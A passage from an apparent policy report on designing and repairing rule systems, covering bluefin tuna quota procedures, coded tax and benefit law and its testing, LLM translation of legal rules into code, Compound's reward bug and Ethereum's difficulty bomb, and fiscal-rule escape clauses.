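The decision was reasonable on this evidence, but the catch-rate problem deserves attention despite the good news. Boats go where the fish are, so catch rates can stay high while a stock shrinks into a smaller area. This happened off Newfoundland before the cod fishery collapsed in 1992. Gene tagging would help reveal such an error in southern bluefin, but its future as an input was in doubt.

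### Atlantic bluefin tuna

The first run of the Atlantic procedure left the western limit at 2,726 tonnes for 2023 and raised the eastern limit from 36,000 to 40,570 tonnes, according to an observer's report published by CCSBT (2023). The second run, in 2025, produced a western limit of 2,568 tonnes, a cut of 6%. The commission instead raised the western limit by 13%, to 3,081.6 tonnes for each year from 2026 to 2028 (ICCAT, 2025).

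The new quota is exactly 120% of the procedure's result. The extra 20% comes from the exceptional circumstances provisions, which allow catches somewhat above the limit so that ordinary overshooting does not call the procedure into question. The commission added this margin to the quota, which left no margin for overshooting. Under a strict reading of the 2023 text, catching the whole new quota would count as exceptional, because the threshold is "20% or more" above the procedure's limit. The 2025 decision treats only catches above 3,081.6 tonnes as exceptional.

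The scientists had failed to agree on whether exceptional circumstances already existed. The commission acknowledged in its text that the procedure's figure should apply in that case. ICCAT (2025) nevertheless described the new limits in a press release as based on the procedure. Under the sharing formula, the higher limit raised the US quota from 1,303 tonnes to about 1,510 and Canada's from 539 to 624.

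A second departure followed within weeks, in January 2026, when the United States announced that it would no longer count its recreational catch towards its quota because the western rules do not expressly require it. ICCAT's *Letter from the United States Delegation regarding recreational catches of western Atlantic* (2026) contains the announcement and the objections of Canada, the European Union and Japan. According to Japan, US anglers caught 451 tonnes in 2024. If they caught as much again and every country filled its quota, the total catch would be about 3,530 tonnes, or 38% above the procedure's result. Canada argued that excluding recreational catches would invalidate all the simulation results, since the tests assumed that the limit covered every fish killed. The chief scientist confirmed in March that the procedure's result included recreational catches. The United States was then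 still considering changes to its domestic regulations.

The US delegation's scientific complaint was stronger. The original operating models assumed that the western stock was probably well below its most productive size. In 2025 ICCAT's scientists accepted a close-kin study as the best available evidence on the stock's size, and it made that assumption very unlikely. Using 48 models had not been enough, because many of them shared the assumption. The chief scientist told managers in March 2026 that the range of models had little grounding in data and needed revision.

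Several delegations resisted a full redesign. They said they had adopted the procedure partly for stability, which they would lose if they had to negotiate a new one every few years. Some preferred to retune the existing formula with updated data. The scientists replied that retuning it on the old models would mean testing it against a view of the stock they no longer believed. They also thought the final changes to the formula might be small.

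The latest check, in July 2026, gave no cause for alarm but did not show that a larger catch is safe. ICCAT's *Report of the Second 2026 Intersessional Meeting of the Bluefin Tuna Species* (2026) gives preliminary results with data up to 2024. Fishing pressure that year was 73% of the reference level in the east and 69% in the west, and neither stock had undergone overfishing since the procedure began. But the models could not reliably estimate the size of the stocks, and a new model that follows both stocks at once did not fit the data acceptably. The data also end before the 2026 increase. In March, four months after voting for that increase, managers had asked for an analysis of it.

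The close-kin evidence may well justify a higher western limit. The review due by 2028 could produce a higher limit from a tested rule, whereas the commission reached 3,081.6 tonnes by taking the largest number it could describe as compatible with the old rule. It has promised to set the 2029 to 2031 limits strictly according to the procedure, subject to the review. That promise will be less credible because the commission has already departed from the rule once.

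### Taxes and benefits

Testing the whole loop would improve many tax and benefit rules. Suppose a benefit pays 40% of the amount by which a person's income fell short of €20,000, based on last year's tax return. Someone earns €20,000, then €5,000, then €20,000 again. The formula correctly calculates a benefit of €6,000 for the bad year, but the person receives it the next year, when their income has recovered. A test would reveal this only if it simulated the delay in the data instead of using each person's current income. It could also simulate late returns, clerical errors and people who never claim.

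Using a range of models would also help, since AI-built economies differ even on whether abolishing taxes raises productivity. Suppose schedule A scores 100 in one simulated economy and 60 in another, while schedule B scores 90 and 85. A planner trained only in the first economy would choose A, but an evaluation across both would favour B, which is more robust. An AI planner can search many more schedules than a fisheries committee, so it is more likely to find one that exploits a quirk shared by all its models. To guard against this, a ministry could reserve some models for the final test, preferably ones built by a separate team.

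Strategic behaviour is a greater difficulty, and it has already caused trouble for the fishery simulations. Larger quotas led Japanese boats in the Atlantic to extend their season, which may have distorted the index that helps set the quota. The eastern Atlantic models also show a burst of young fish in the 1990s that coincides with a period of known illegal catches, so part of it may come from bad records. The problem would be larger in a tax model, where the whole population under study is people, who can respond strategically to a rule as fish cannot. Its operating models would need to include taxpayers who hide income, change jobs or wait for a better rule, and economists disagree about these responses at least as much as biologists disagree about tuna. Tax agencies do have far more data on their subjects, though mostly about behaviour under past rules.

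Objectives are also harder to agree on in economic policy. Fishing countries can accept a formula for the total catch because they bargain separately over who gets it. A Pew officer quoted in Mongabay's *Indonesia falls short in bid to increase its share of southern bluefin* (2025) called the southern bluefin procedure a "gold standard", yet members still fought over national shares. A tax schedule itself determines who pays, and no simulation can decide how much a gain to a poor household should count against a loss to a rich one. The closest counterpart to a catch limit is a rule that scales everyone's payments equally, such as Sweden's pension balancing. But a pensioner could not tolerate the 35% cut that a fishing fleet might survive. The permitted changes would have to be much smaller, so the rule would take longer to correct a mistake.

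## Version control, amendment of code and repair of past decisions

Pilots and simulations miss some faults. When an agency finds one, perhaps years later and after several further changes to the rule, it has to work out which decisions were wrong and what each should have been. Whether it can do so depends largely on the records it kept.

### What an agency has to keep

Suppose a claimant appeals in 2029 against a benefit decision from March 2026. To recalculate the benefit, the agency needs the legal text that applied at the time, the code it was running, and parameters such as rates and thresholds. If a machine-learning model estimated the claimant's income, the agency also needs the version it used. A record has to link the decision to each of these items.

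The agency also needs the data it held at the time. If the claimant corrected an income figure in May and the database overwrote the March entry, the agency could not tell from a recalculation whether an error was its own or came from the claimant's late report. Each fact therefore needs two dates, one for when it was true and one for when the agency learned it.

Programmers use version control, which stores every past version of a file along with who changed it, when and why. The reasons are as useful as the changes, because without them a later reviewer may mistake a deliberate exception for an error and remove it.

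Even the legal text can be hard to determine. In France, as Silber points out, only the original law and its successive amendments have legal force, not the consolidated version that most people read.

Bae (2026), in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, measured how much transitional provisions and outdated law affect the results of coded rules. South Korea changed its definition of a small or medium enterprise in 2015, but an addendum outside the main text let firms that already had this status keep it until 31 March 2018. Bae coded the rules and compared the results with the status that listed companies had disclosed. Including the addendum's concession raised agreement from 83–86% to 89–90%. In a separate test on US income tax, using the previous year's law changed the bill by 1% or more on half of the returns.

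### One amendment from proposal to release

Suppose a benefit pays €600 a month, minus half of any earnings above €300, and parliament raises that limit to €400 from 1 July. Comparing the two texts shows one changed number, but comparing the decisions they produce shows that most working claimants gain €50 and that people who earn between €1,500 and €1,600 qualify for the first time. The agency may hold no data on these newly eligible people. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026) compares different encodings of the same law by the decisions they produce.

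The next step is to test the code on cases with known answers, especially at the boundaries of €300, €400, €1,500 and €1,600. *CUTECat* (2024), a tool for testing coded law, generated hundreds of thousands of cases from French and US rules in under seven hours of computing time, but lawyers still have to determine the right answers.

In a parallel run, the new version processes live cases while the old one still determines payments. Suppose the amendment should change payments for only the 9,000 current claimants who earn more than €300. If the two versions disagree on 9,120 people, someone has to explain the other 120 before release. The parallel run cannot test newly eligible people, who have not applied yet, so the agency has to invent cases for them.

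The official who approves the change should approve the exact version that passed the tests. A hash, a short code computed from a file, makes this easy to check because it changes if anyone alters a single character.

From the start date, the software has to keep both limits and apply the one in force for the month a claim covers. In August the agency will still be deciding claims for June, which fall under the old limit.

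Rollback, or returning to the previous version, can take minutes if the new software has not changed the database in ways the old software cannot read. But by then the €400 limit is law, and the old code, which applies €300, underpays people. The agency needs either legal authority to make provisional payments or a plan to top up the payments later.

Rollback also does not correct past payments. If an error causes an agency to overpay 10,000 people by €40 a month and the agency rolls back after six months, the next payment will be right, but the agency will already have overpaid €2.4 million. If the error paid too little, restoring the old code does not clear the rent arrears that some people will have built up.

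### Keeping law and code together

In French agencies, lawyers write a detailed specification of the law, and programmers turn it into code, often without looking at the statute again. Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021) found in *Catala* that the specifications were often ambiguous, so programmers spent hours on the phone with the lawyers. Tight budgets also limited the number and quality of test cases.

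The programming language Catala places each piece of code directly below the legal paragraph it implements. Like most legal drafting, it states a general rule first and exceptions later. US tax law, for example, exempts up to $250,000 of profit on the sale of a home, and a later paragraph raises this to $500,000 for some couples. A Catala programmer writes the exception beside the later paragraph without changing the general rule. If Congress amends that paragraph, programmers know which code to revise. A companion tool, catleg, flags expired articles in French law and shows where the legal text in a Catala file differs from a reference version.

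Coding French family benefits this way exposed an error in OpenFisca, the open-source software behind a state benefits simulator. OpenFisca had applied an income cap to one-child families in overseas territories, who are exempt from it. The error was corrected after Merigoux and colleagues reported it. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes it as a fault in the benefit agency's production software, but the original paper found it only in the simulator, which gives people information and does not pay benefits.

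A later project covered housing benefits, which cost about €18 billion a year and reach more than 5.5 million recipients. Merigoux, Alauzen and Slimani (2022), in *Règles, calcul et politique*, could not use the agency's code, because one system was unreadable and the other unpublished. They recoded the rules from 106 pages of law, which took up to two months of one person's time. The law contained errors. One ministerial order gave a figure of €459 instead of €59.47, and a table of parameters was missing. The government corrected both on 29 July 2022. The team also found that the agency asked claimants for a date of conception, which is medical information, probably because this simplified the calculation.

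The French tax authority is replacing its income tax software, which dates from 1990, with a system called Mlang, according to *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code*. Bae reports that Mlang gave the right answer in all 476 usable cases from the authority's private tests for 2018.

Reading the code is a weaker check than running it. Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko reversed one comparison sign in a piece of Catala code and showed it to 18 law students. Seven students said they could certify that the code matched the law, but only two of those seven had spotted the error. The researchers call this encouraging because none of the students had programmed before. But an agency that relied on the students' certification would have released a faulty rule.

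### When text and code disagree

Courts normally treat the legal text as binding and code that departs from it as wrong. In practice, code can also lead officials to change the text. When the French benefits agency says it cannot program a housing regulation, the ministry rewrites the regulation. The ministries that supervise the agency have no access to its code, so they have little means of checking the agency's claim.

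"Rules as code" projects try to avoid such conflicts by publishing an official machine-readable version of a rule. Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* describes a process in which officials would review the law, a plain-language version and the code together, and all three would be official. Making all three official does not settle which prevails if they differ. A legislature could decide in advance that the legal text prevails, but that nobody owes a penalty for relying on the published code.

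Such projects also need an owner. Digital Government Hub's *Project Snapshot* (2022) describes Mes Aides, a French benefits simulator that launched in 2014 and ran on OpenFisca. The government merged it into a broader platform in 2020 after internal disputes over authority. In the United States, no government agency publishes the code that decides who is eligible for benefits.

Some disagreements arise because the law has more than one plausible reading. Bae cites a study in which legally trained coders of Australia's Copyright Act produced different programs unless they first agreed on key terms. In the Korean case, it was unclear whether firms that lost their protected status in 2018 then received three years' grace. Bae read the law as giving them none, and company disclosures supported that reading in 130 of the 189 cases where the two readings gave different results. A court could still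 reject Bae's reading, which would make it a systemic error. An agency that had recorded which reading it used could then find the affected decisions quickly.

### Language models as translators

Language models can now write much of this code, and their accuracy has risen quickly. In experiments that ended in February 2025, Digital Government Hub asked GPT-4o for the rules of US food and health benefits in several states. When given no policy documents, the model got every income and asset limit wrong, but it was always right about citizenship and work requirements, which vary less between states.

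*From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models* (Graus, 2026) tested how well GPT-5.1 could generate rules for Dutch environmental permits. Even when Graus specified the inputs and outputs, the generated rules agreed with the government's own on only 51–53% of test cases. The test was strict because it gave rare combinations of facts the same weight as common ones, and Graus ran the model with step-by-step reasoning switched off. One generated rule for wind turbines had almost the same structure as the official one but gave the same answer only 30% of the time.

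Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026), in *Law And Order*, had newer models translate US tax forms into code. Their method writes a separate function for each box on a form, runs the program on worked examples and rewrites any function that gives a wrong value. Self-debugging also revises the program after tests, but it doesn't trace errors to individual boxes. The final test used returns written by accountants that the models had not seen.

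| Model | One attempt | Self-debugging | Box-by-box repair |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5 (medium) | 17.5% | 37.5% | 95% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52.5% | 95% | 85% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55% | 92.5% | 72.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 62.5% | 95% | 85% |
| GPT-6 | 95% | 100% | 100% |

Each figure is the share of returns that were entirely correct. The abstract compares the paper's 100% with 66% for the best model alone, but the 66% is for GPT-6 filling in returns directly, with web search. GPT-6 reached 95% when it wrote a program in one attempt, so repair added only five points. Simple self-debugging also outperformed the paper's method with both Claude models and Kimi.

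The paper counts 51 test returns, although the percentages for generated programs fit a total of 40. Even a perfect score on all 51 would be compatible with a true error rate of nearly 6%, or almost 600,000 wrong bills in a country with ten million taxpayers. Tax forms are also easier than statutes, because the tax authority has already interpreted the law and gathered each year's changes in one place.

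The expected answers should come from someone other than the person who interpreted the law for the program. Otherwise the answers and the program may contain the same misreading, and the program will pass its tests. Bae used company disclosures for this reason, although companies can misread the law too.

### Rules that execute themselves

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain jointly. Programs on it can hold and pay out money without an official who could refuse to apply a faulty rule.

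Compound, a lending system on the Ethereum blockchain, rewards its users with a token called COMP, whose holders vote on changes to the code. Proposal 62, which took effect on 29 September 2021 after a vote of 729,781 to 0, was meant to set separate reward rates for lenders and borrowers, but a bug let some users claim far more COMP than they were due. The founder, Robert Leshner, said there were "no admin controls or community tools to disable the COMP distribution", NewsBTC reported. The repair was delayed because any change required a seven-day process of review, voting and a timelock, which is a compulsory wait between approval and effect. Blockworks' *Leading DeFi Protocol Compound Leaked Over $100 Million in Rewards* reports that Compound had introduced this process partly to stop anyone from rushing malicious code through.

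Within hours, a member proposed switching off rewards temporarily. Voters approved the proposal, but the member cancelled it on 6 October because it would have broken other services that relied on Compound. Proposal 64, which repaired the code, passed without opposition and took effect on 8 October, nine days after the bug. Some affected users still could not claim their rewards until a later patch.

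Press estimates of the value of the tokens lost or at risk ranged from $80 million to more than $100 million. Compound (2021) reported in its digest of 14 October that users had wrongly claimed about 363,000 COMP and returned 163,000 of them, or 45%. Another 130,000 had been open to wrongful claims but never left the system. The total exposure was therefore about 493,000 COMP, compared with an early estimate of 280,000.

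Tally, a newsletter on blockchain governance, described two ways to act faster. A small group could hold emergency powers, as at Compound's competitor Aave, or proposals that win a larger majority could face a shorter delay. A shorter delay would have suited Proposal 64, but Proposal 62 had also passed unanimously, so a high threshold cannot replace testing. A long delay makes more sense for new payment rules than for a pause, because a pause cannot empty the fund. Even a pause can do damage, though, as the cancelled proposal shows.

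Ethereum's developers built in a timed slowdown to force an amendment. Computers called miners originally competed to solve puzzles for the right to add blocks of transactions. The developers planned to replace mining with proof of stake, in which participants put up a deposit instead. To make it hard to stay with mining, they included a "difficulty bomb" that would make the puzzles exponentially harder and eventually bring the network nearly to a halt.

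The replacement took longer than planned, so the developers kept postponing the bomb. Spark's *Difficulty Bomb* lists six delays, in October 2017, February 2019, January 2020, August 2021, December 2021 and June 2022. Each required the people who ran the network's computers to install new software. Locke's *Ethereum dodges 'difficulty bomb' again as 'Gray Glacier' update goes live* (2022) reports that the last delay took effect on 30 June 2022. It postponed the bomb by 700,000 blocks, which Beiko's *Gray Glacier Upgrade Announcement* (2022) estimates at roughly 100 days. Ethereum switched to proof of stake that September.

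The bomb prevented the network from staying with mining by default, but for almost five years its main effect was a series of decisions to postpone it. It did at least give warning by taking effect gradually. The Ethereum Improvement Proposal *EIP-5133* estimated that the time between blocks would grow by 0.1 seconds in mid-September and by 0.6 to 1.2 seconds (about 5% to 10%) in early October. A benefit that shrank each month until parliament replaced the formula would put similar pressure on legislators, but claimants would lose money while legislators delayed.

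### Repairing past decisions

Remediation means recalculating past decisions and repaying the people a faulty rule harmed. Suppose a benefit formula understated everyone's rent for 18 months. The agency can rerun every decision from that period with corrected code and the original data to find most of the people affected. The rerun has to include refusals, which do not appear in payment records. People who never applied because an online calculator showed they would get nothing leave no record, so the agency can reach them only through publicity.

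The recalculation should correct the fault and keep everything else as it was at the time, even if parliament has since raised the thresholds. It also has to account for effects on other payments. If an extra €50 a month in housing benefit would have reduced another benefit by €20, the agency owes the claimant €30 a month, or €540 over 18 months.

The agency can repay people automatically or ask them to claim. Suppose it owes 100,000 people €300 each. If it asks for claims and only 40% respond, it keeps €18 million that belongs to the others, who are likely to include many of those least able to deal with forms. Automatic repayment is the better default where the records are good. Where an agency has collected false debts, as in Robodebt, its receipts show much of what it has to return. Claims are still necessary for losses the agency cannot see, such as interest on a loan taken out to pay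 the rent.

People who were overpaid are harder to deal with. Compound's Proposal 65, which was open for voting on 14 October 2021, listed everyone with excess rewards and subtracted the excess from their balance. A user with 100 tokens, 70 of them credited by mistake, would keep 30. A user with the same excess who had withdrawn all but 20 tokens would drop to zero, with a recorded debt of 50. There was no means of enforcing the debts, and clearing them for people who had returned their tokens would take another vote.

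Subtracting an overpayment from future benefits is simple to program, but it can leave a claimant without money for food. After failed attempts to modernise the French military's pay system, some families learned years later that they owed the state enormous sums. An agency could write off small amounts and payments that people had no reason to question, and recover the rest in instalments. At €20 a month, a €720 overpayment takes three years to recover. Recovery is easier to justify when the mistake was obvious, as with one Compound transaction reportedly worth nearly $30 million, too much to be mistaken for an ordinary reward. But letting people keep an excess can seem unfair to those who never received it, as with the notch in US pensions.

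### Rebuilding an AI-designed rule

An agency that saves only the final formula of an AI-designed rule may be unable to correct it later. Suppose an AI planner designed a tax schedule in a simulation where workers could not hide income, and auditors later find that high earners do. Cutting the top rate by hand may cause new problems because the planner chose all the rates together, and the rate in one bracket can affect incomes in another, as in the economy of Zheng and colleagues. To redesign the schedule properly, the agency has to add tax evasion to the simulator and train the planner again. For this it needs the objective, the simulator, the training data and settings, the software versions and the random seeds (the starting numbers for the random choices made during training).

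A contractor may own some of these or withdraw the model. An agency can store its own copy of a model with downloadable weights, but if it rents access, it needs a contract that keeps the old version available.

Even with everything saved, a second run may produce a different rule. Graus generated each Dutch permit rule five times, with a different example in the instructions each time. In the better of the two set-ups, a third of the rules matched the official version completely in at least one run, but average agreement was 53%. Graus was translating existing law, and training a planner involves other sources of variation, but repeating the training in a similar way would be a useful check before adoption. If ten training runs produce top tax rates ranging from 35% to 60%, the rate in the chosen schedule depends a lot on chance.

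Repayment is also harder when parliament has enacted an AI system's formula as law. When code departs from a statute, the statute shows what each person should have received. But when the faulty formula is itself the law, no separate text gives the right amount. The system's objective shows what the designers wanted, but several schedules may satisfy it about equally well and give the same person different refunds. Parliament would have to choose one replacement schedule and decide how far back it applies.

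## Escape clauses and the suspension of fiscal rules

An escape clause is a provision written in advance that temporarily suspends a rule under stated conditions. Even a sound rule can do harm in an emergency. A government that keeps to its deficit limit during a pandemic has to cut spending or raise taxes while people are losing their jobs. Rewriting the limit would make little sense if the old one will be suitable again in two years. Without an escape clause, a government has to improvise, as British ministers did when they needed a new law to suspend part of the triple lock.

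Most experience with suspending economic rules comes from fiscal rules, which are lasting numerical limits on a government's deficit, debt or spending. By the end of 2024, 122 economies had at least one, according to the International Monetary Fund (IMF) survey *Fiscal Rules and Fiscal Councils* (Alonso, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025). The governments these rules restrain are also the ones that ask to suspend them.

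### The parts of an escape clause

An escape clause has to specify what triggers it, who invokes and approves it, what it suspends, for how long, and how the rule resumes. Germany and the European Union have answered these questions differently.

| | Germany's constitutional borrowing limit | EU national escape clause |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Natural disaster or unusual emergency outside the government's control, with a major effect on public finances | Exceptional circumstances outside the country's control, with a major effect on public finances |
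| Who asks | Usually the government | The member state |
| Who approves | An absolute majority of parliament | The Council, made up of member states' ministers, after a recommendation from the European Commission |
| What it suspends | The limit on borrowing | The limit on spending growth |
| How long | One budget year at a time | Until a date the Council sets |
| Return | A repayment plan that parliament approves with the suspension | The spending limit applies again, and the country's next plan has to deal with the extra debt |

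An escape clause with a vague trigger is easy to invoke without good cause. *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification* (Halac and Yared, 2016) points out that Germany's clause used to require only a "distortion of the macroeconomic equilibrium", which a government could find in almost any recession. A numerical trigger, such as a 2% fall in GDP, is harder to abuse. But it would not cover an earthquake that destroys one region, and it might be set off by a reported fall of 2.1% that statisticians later revise to 1.8%. A clause also needs a separate test for when the emergency is over, for the same reason that the unemployment triggers do.

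The approval needed to invoke an escape clause ranges from a presidential decree in Azerbaijan to a vote of parliament in Grenada and Mongolia. Ireland and Panama also consider the opinion of a fiscal council, an independent body that monitors public finances. Similarly, under the "exceptional circumstances" provisions for tuna fisheries, scientists advise and governments decide.

An escape clause can suspend the whole rule or allow extra spending only for a stated purpose. A narrow suspension gives a government less freedom to overspend, but it encourages officials to relabel other spending to fit that purpose. With an AI-designed tax schedule, even a narrow suspension could have wide effects because the rates depend on one another. Designers could train an emergency schedule alongside the main one and simulate switching between the two. Otherwise, they might not notice that people who expect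 lower rates next year will postpone income, as workers learned to do in the simulation by Zheng and colleagues.

It is easy to neglect how a fiscal rule resumes after an override. Suppose a town's spending limit is 10 and rises by 3% a year, and voters approve 14 for one year. The next year's limit is 14.42 if the new figure becomes the base, or 10.3 if the old limit returns. Coate (2014), in *Optimal Fiscal Limits*, notes that American tax limits have used both methods, and a third in which politicians must propose how many years the higher rate will last.

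### Commitment and flexibility

A strict limit stops a government from overspending but also from responding to a real emergency. Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, analysed this trade-off for a person who is tempted to spend instead of saving, and applied the results to governments that value spending more than their citizens do. In their model, only the spender learns how great the need for spending is. If outsiders could verify that need, a contract could state the right budget for each situation.

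Suppose a country has 100 to divide between this year and next. If it spends $c$ this year, the government values the outcome at

$$\theta \ln c + \beta \ln(100-c)$$

Here $\theta$ is the need for spending now, which is 1 in a normal year and 1.5 in an emergency, and $\beta$ is the weight on next year. Citizens have a $\beta$ of 1, so they want to spend 50 in a normal year and 60 in an emergency. Suppose the law permits only those two budgets. A government with a $\beta$ of 0.9 would like to spend about 53 in a normal year, but it prefers 50 to 60, so it will choose honestly. With a $\beta$ of 0.8, it prefers 60 and will claim an emergency every year, unless the normal budget is raised to slightly more than 51. If $\beta$ is below two-thirds, the budgets needed to keep the government honest are worse for citizens than a single budget for both situations.

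When needs can take any value within a range, the best rule always makes all governments whose needs exceed a certain level spend the same amount. A higher amount would be more than citizens want even in the worst emergency. Amador and colleagues derived the conditions under which a simple cap, with free choice below it, is the best rule overall.

A cap still leaves too little money in the worst emergencies if the government's bias is large. Halac and Yared therefore added a costly audit that reveals the true need. If audits are cheap enough, the best rule is a cap with an escape clause. Under this rule, the government either spends freely up to the cap or requests an audit and receives the budget that the need justifies. In the example, a government with a $\beta$ of 0.5 could then have 60 in an emergency but could not claim it in a normal year. Auditing every budget is never the best policy,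 no matter how cheap audits are.

If audits are more expensive, it can be better to audit mid-sized requests and approve the largest without an audit. But this requires society to stick to budgets after an audit even though it knows they are wrong. If it cannot, a cap with an escape clause is the best rule whenever auditing is worthwhile. *Cap and Escape in Trade Agreements* (Beshkar and Bond, 2017) describes the same structure in world trade rules, which let governments choose any tariff below a negotiated cap but require verification for a higher one.

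AI could make such audits cheaper, for instance by comparing a ministry's claims with tax receipts and payroll data within days. But the theory assumes that an audit reveals the truth, and a government that supplies the data could mislead an AI model just as it could mislead a human auditor.

### When breaking the rule is part of the design

Governments can also break a limit without invoking any clause. *Fiscal Rules and Discretion Under Limited Enforcement* (Halac and Yared, 2022) cites IMF figures showing that governments comply with fiscal limits only about half the time. The paper studies a society that can enforce limits only by punishing breaches, using limited punishments that also hurt the public, such as higher interest rates on government debt.

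Suppose a government will break a tight limit in every crisis, and the resulting penalty costs citizens 6. The government would always respect a looser limit, but the extra borrowing would cost citizens 1 in each normal year. Crisis spending is the same under both limits. If a crisis comes one year in 20, the tight limit costs an average of 0.3 a year in penalties and saves 0.95 in borrowing costs, so it is the better choice. If a crisis comes one year in four, the penalties average 1.5 a year and the savings 0.75, so the looser limit is better.

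Halac and Yared prove a more general version of this result. Under the best rule, a government breaks the limit in a severe crisis only if the available penalties are weak and such crises are relatively rare. With stronger penalties, society can set a tighter limit and the government will break it less often. The rule should also impose the maximum penalty for any breach, however small, and none on a government that stays within the limit. Milder penalties would still do society some harm but would keep fewer governments within the limit.

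A breach therefore does not prove that a rule has failed. Halac and Yared see the same logic in escape clauses that require costly measures later, such as the one in Switzerland's debt brake. But a penalty that depends on reputation can weaken over time. Chile's government broke its fiscal rule in 2009, and the next administration continued to ignore it.

### Overrides that need approval

Another way to control a suspension is to ask the people whom the rule protects. In Coate's model, a politician may exceed a spending limit if a representative voter agrees. Suppose the limit is 10, the voter's ideal turns out to be 12, and the politician wants 17. The voter dislikes a shortfall and an excess equally. If the voter says no, spending will be 10, which is 2 below the ideal. The voter will therefore accept anything up to 14, which is 2 above it. In general, with an ideal of $\sigma$ and a limit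 of $l$, the largest proposal that can pass is

$$\sigma + (\sigma - l) = 2\sigma - l$$

The politician proposes 14, which leaves the voter no better off than at 10. The politician gets all the benefit of the flexibility because he or she controls the proposal. The voter gains only if the politician shares the voter's preferences and proposes 12.

*Optimal fiscal limits with overrides* (Coate and Milton 2019) shows that limiting the size of override proposals can make citizens better off. If no override may exceed 13, the politician proposes 13 and the voter's loss falls from 2 to 1. However, the designer must set this second limit before anyone knows what the emergency will be. If a disaster raises the voter's ideal to 18, even an honest politician can offer only 13, which is 5 too little.

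In most countries parliament decides whether to suspend a fiscal rule, and the governing party may control parliament. Japan's Public Finance Act forbids the government to issue bonds to cover a deficit, but a special act, passed by a simple majority, can permit them. Governments have repeatedly passed such acts, and Arawatari and Ono (2026), in *Optimal Supermajority Threshold for Suspending Fiscal Rules*, conclude that this made the ban ineffective. In their model, two parties favour different public goods, and a governing party that may lose the next election borrows to spend now on the good it prefers. A spending cap limits this borrowing unless the government's share of seats reaches the threshold for suspending the cap.

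A simple majority is too low a threshold for overriding the spending cap because every government in the model has at least half the seats, so the cap would not restrain any of them. A government with 51% of seats would spend the extra money on things that nearly half the voters value less. Letting a government spend is more reasonable when it has 80% of seats, because most voters then share its priorities. The best threshold lies somewhere between a simple majority and unanimity. It should be higher if the cap is looser, and it does not depend on how much debt the country already has.

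Arawatari and Ono also find that polarization lowers the best threshold. They measure welfare by adding up all voters, and the government's supporters are always the larger group, so letting them have their way becomes more valuable as the two sides' preferences move apart. This conclusion depends heavily on the model's assumptions. The model covers changes in what voters want, not disasters. It also spreads seat shares evenly between none and all, so two-thirds of governments would hold a two-thirds majority. Few real governments do, so the same threshold would be much stricter in practice.

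Piguillem and Riboni (2020), in *Fiscal Rules as Bargaining Chips*, give nearly the opposite advice on polarization, because in their model the government always has to win over the opposition. If the two sides fail to agree, the fiscal rule applies, so the opposition can demand a share of the spending in return for its consent. The US Congress repeatedly raised the spending caps in its Budget Control Act of 2011 through such deals. The concessions increase spending, but they also make borrowing more expensive for the government. A party that expects concessions when it is out of power also has less reason to spend everything now. On balance, debt grows more slowly than it would without a rule.

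When polarization is strong, Piguillem and Riboni recommend a harsh default outcome, such as a government shutdown, because it gives the opposition the most bargaining power. A balanced budget works better as the default when polarization is weak. They also find that negotiable rules produce higher welfare than rules nobody can waive. Their disagreement with Arawatari and Ono is about whether a government with enough seats can act alone, which would leave the opposition with no bargaining power.

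### How countries have used their clauses

More than two-thirds of fiscal rules had an escape clause by 2024, over twice the share in 2000. Countries rarely used these clauses before the pandemic, with fewer than two active in an average year during the 2010s. In 2020, 50 countries activated a clause or suspended their rules in some other way. Alonso and colleagues count 52 active clauses that year, 48 in 2021, 38 in 2022, 36 in 2023 and 10 in 2024.

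Grenada activated its clause in 2024 after a hurricane, so not all ten were left over from the pandemic. Hungary and Panama still had active clauses from earlier years. Iceland first used its clause when an airline went bankrupt, then extended it through 2025 because of the pandemic. Much of the fall between 2023 and 2024 probably resulted from a single decision to end the EU-wide suspension.

Many clauses do not require the government to publish a plan for returning to the rule. Among clauses that set a time limit, the average limit rose from one year in 2000 to 1.7 years in 2024. Honduras sets no final deadline but requires its government to reduce the deficit by at least 0.5% of GDP a year until it reaches 1%. At the minimum pace, a deficit of 5% would take eight years to correct.

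A correction mechanism specifies what a government must do after it breaks a limit or a suspension ends. About 40% of countries with fiscal rules had one in 2024, up from 4% in 2000. Some only require the government to submit a plan. In others, such as those of Costa Rica and Slovakia, debt above a set threshold triggers adjustments already set out in law.

These preset mechanisms seem to reduce borrowing costs. *Fiscal Guardrails against High Debt and Looming Spending Pressures* (Acalin, Alonso-Albarran and colleagues, 2025) compared spreads, the extra interest a government pays compared with a very safe borrower, in countries that adopted such mechanisms and similar countries that did not. Alonso and colleagues report that spreads were about 0.3 percentage points lower after six months and 0.75 points lower after a year. A government that borrows €20 billion would save €150 million a year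 if its spread were 0.75 points lower.

The savings would be smaller in many rich countries. Alonso and colleagues also give the reductions as shares, about 10% and more than 25%, which implies that spreads would otherwise have been around three percentage points. A government whose spread is only half a point has much less to gain. The estimate may also be too high, because a government that adopts a strict mechanism may announce other reforms at the same time, and investors respond to both.

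Preset corrections can also do damage if they force spending cuts during a recession. A mechanism could avoid this by delaying the adjustment until output has recovered, but it would then need the same kind of test that determines when the escape clause ends.

### The European Union

The EU has two kinds of escape clause, and the general one covers every member state in a severe downturn. The Commission activated it for the first time in March 2020. A year later, the Commission proposed to end the suspension once economic activity had returned to its level at the end of 2019. Activity reached that level around the end of 2021, and the Commission planned to restore the limits in 2023. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the Commission kept the clause active until the end of 2023. Alonso and colleagues say the war led to the extensions for 2021 to 2023, but it can explain only the last one.

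The old rules never fully returned. In April 2024 the EU replaced them with a new system that gives each country a maximum growth rate for net spending over four or five years. Less than a year later, the Commission invited all member states to use the national escape clause to spend more on defence.

The Council of the EU's *Council Recommendation allowing Spain to deviate from the maximum growth rates* (2026) lets Spain exceed its spending path from 2025 to 2028 by the increase in its defence spending since 2024, up to 1.5% of GDP. Spain spent 0.9% of GDP on defence in 2024, so if it spends 2% in 2027, it may exceed the path by 1.1% of GDP. If it spends 3%, the increase is 2.1% of GDP, but it may exceed the path by only 1.5% and must fit the remaining 0.6% within the ordinary limit. The 1.5% ceiling works like a cap on override proposals.

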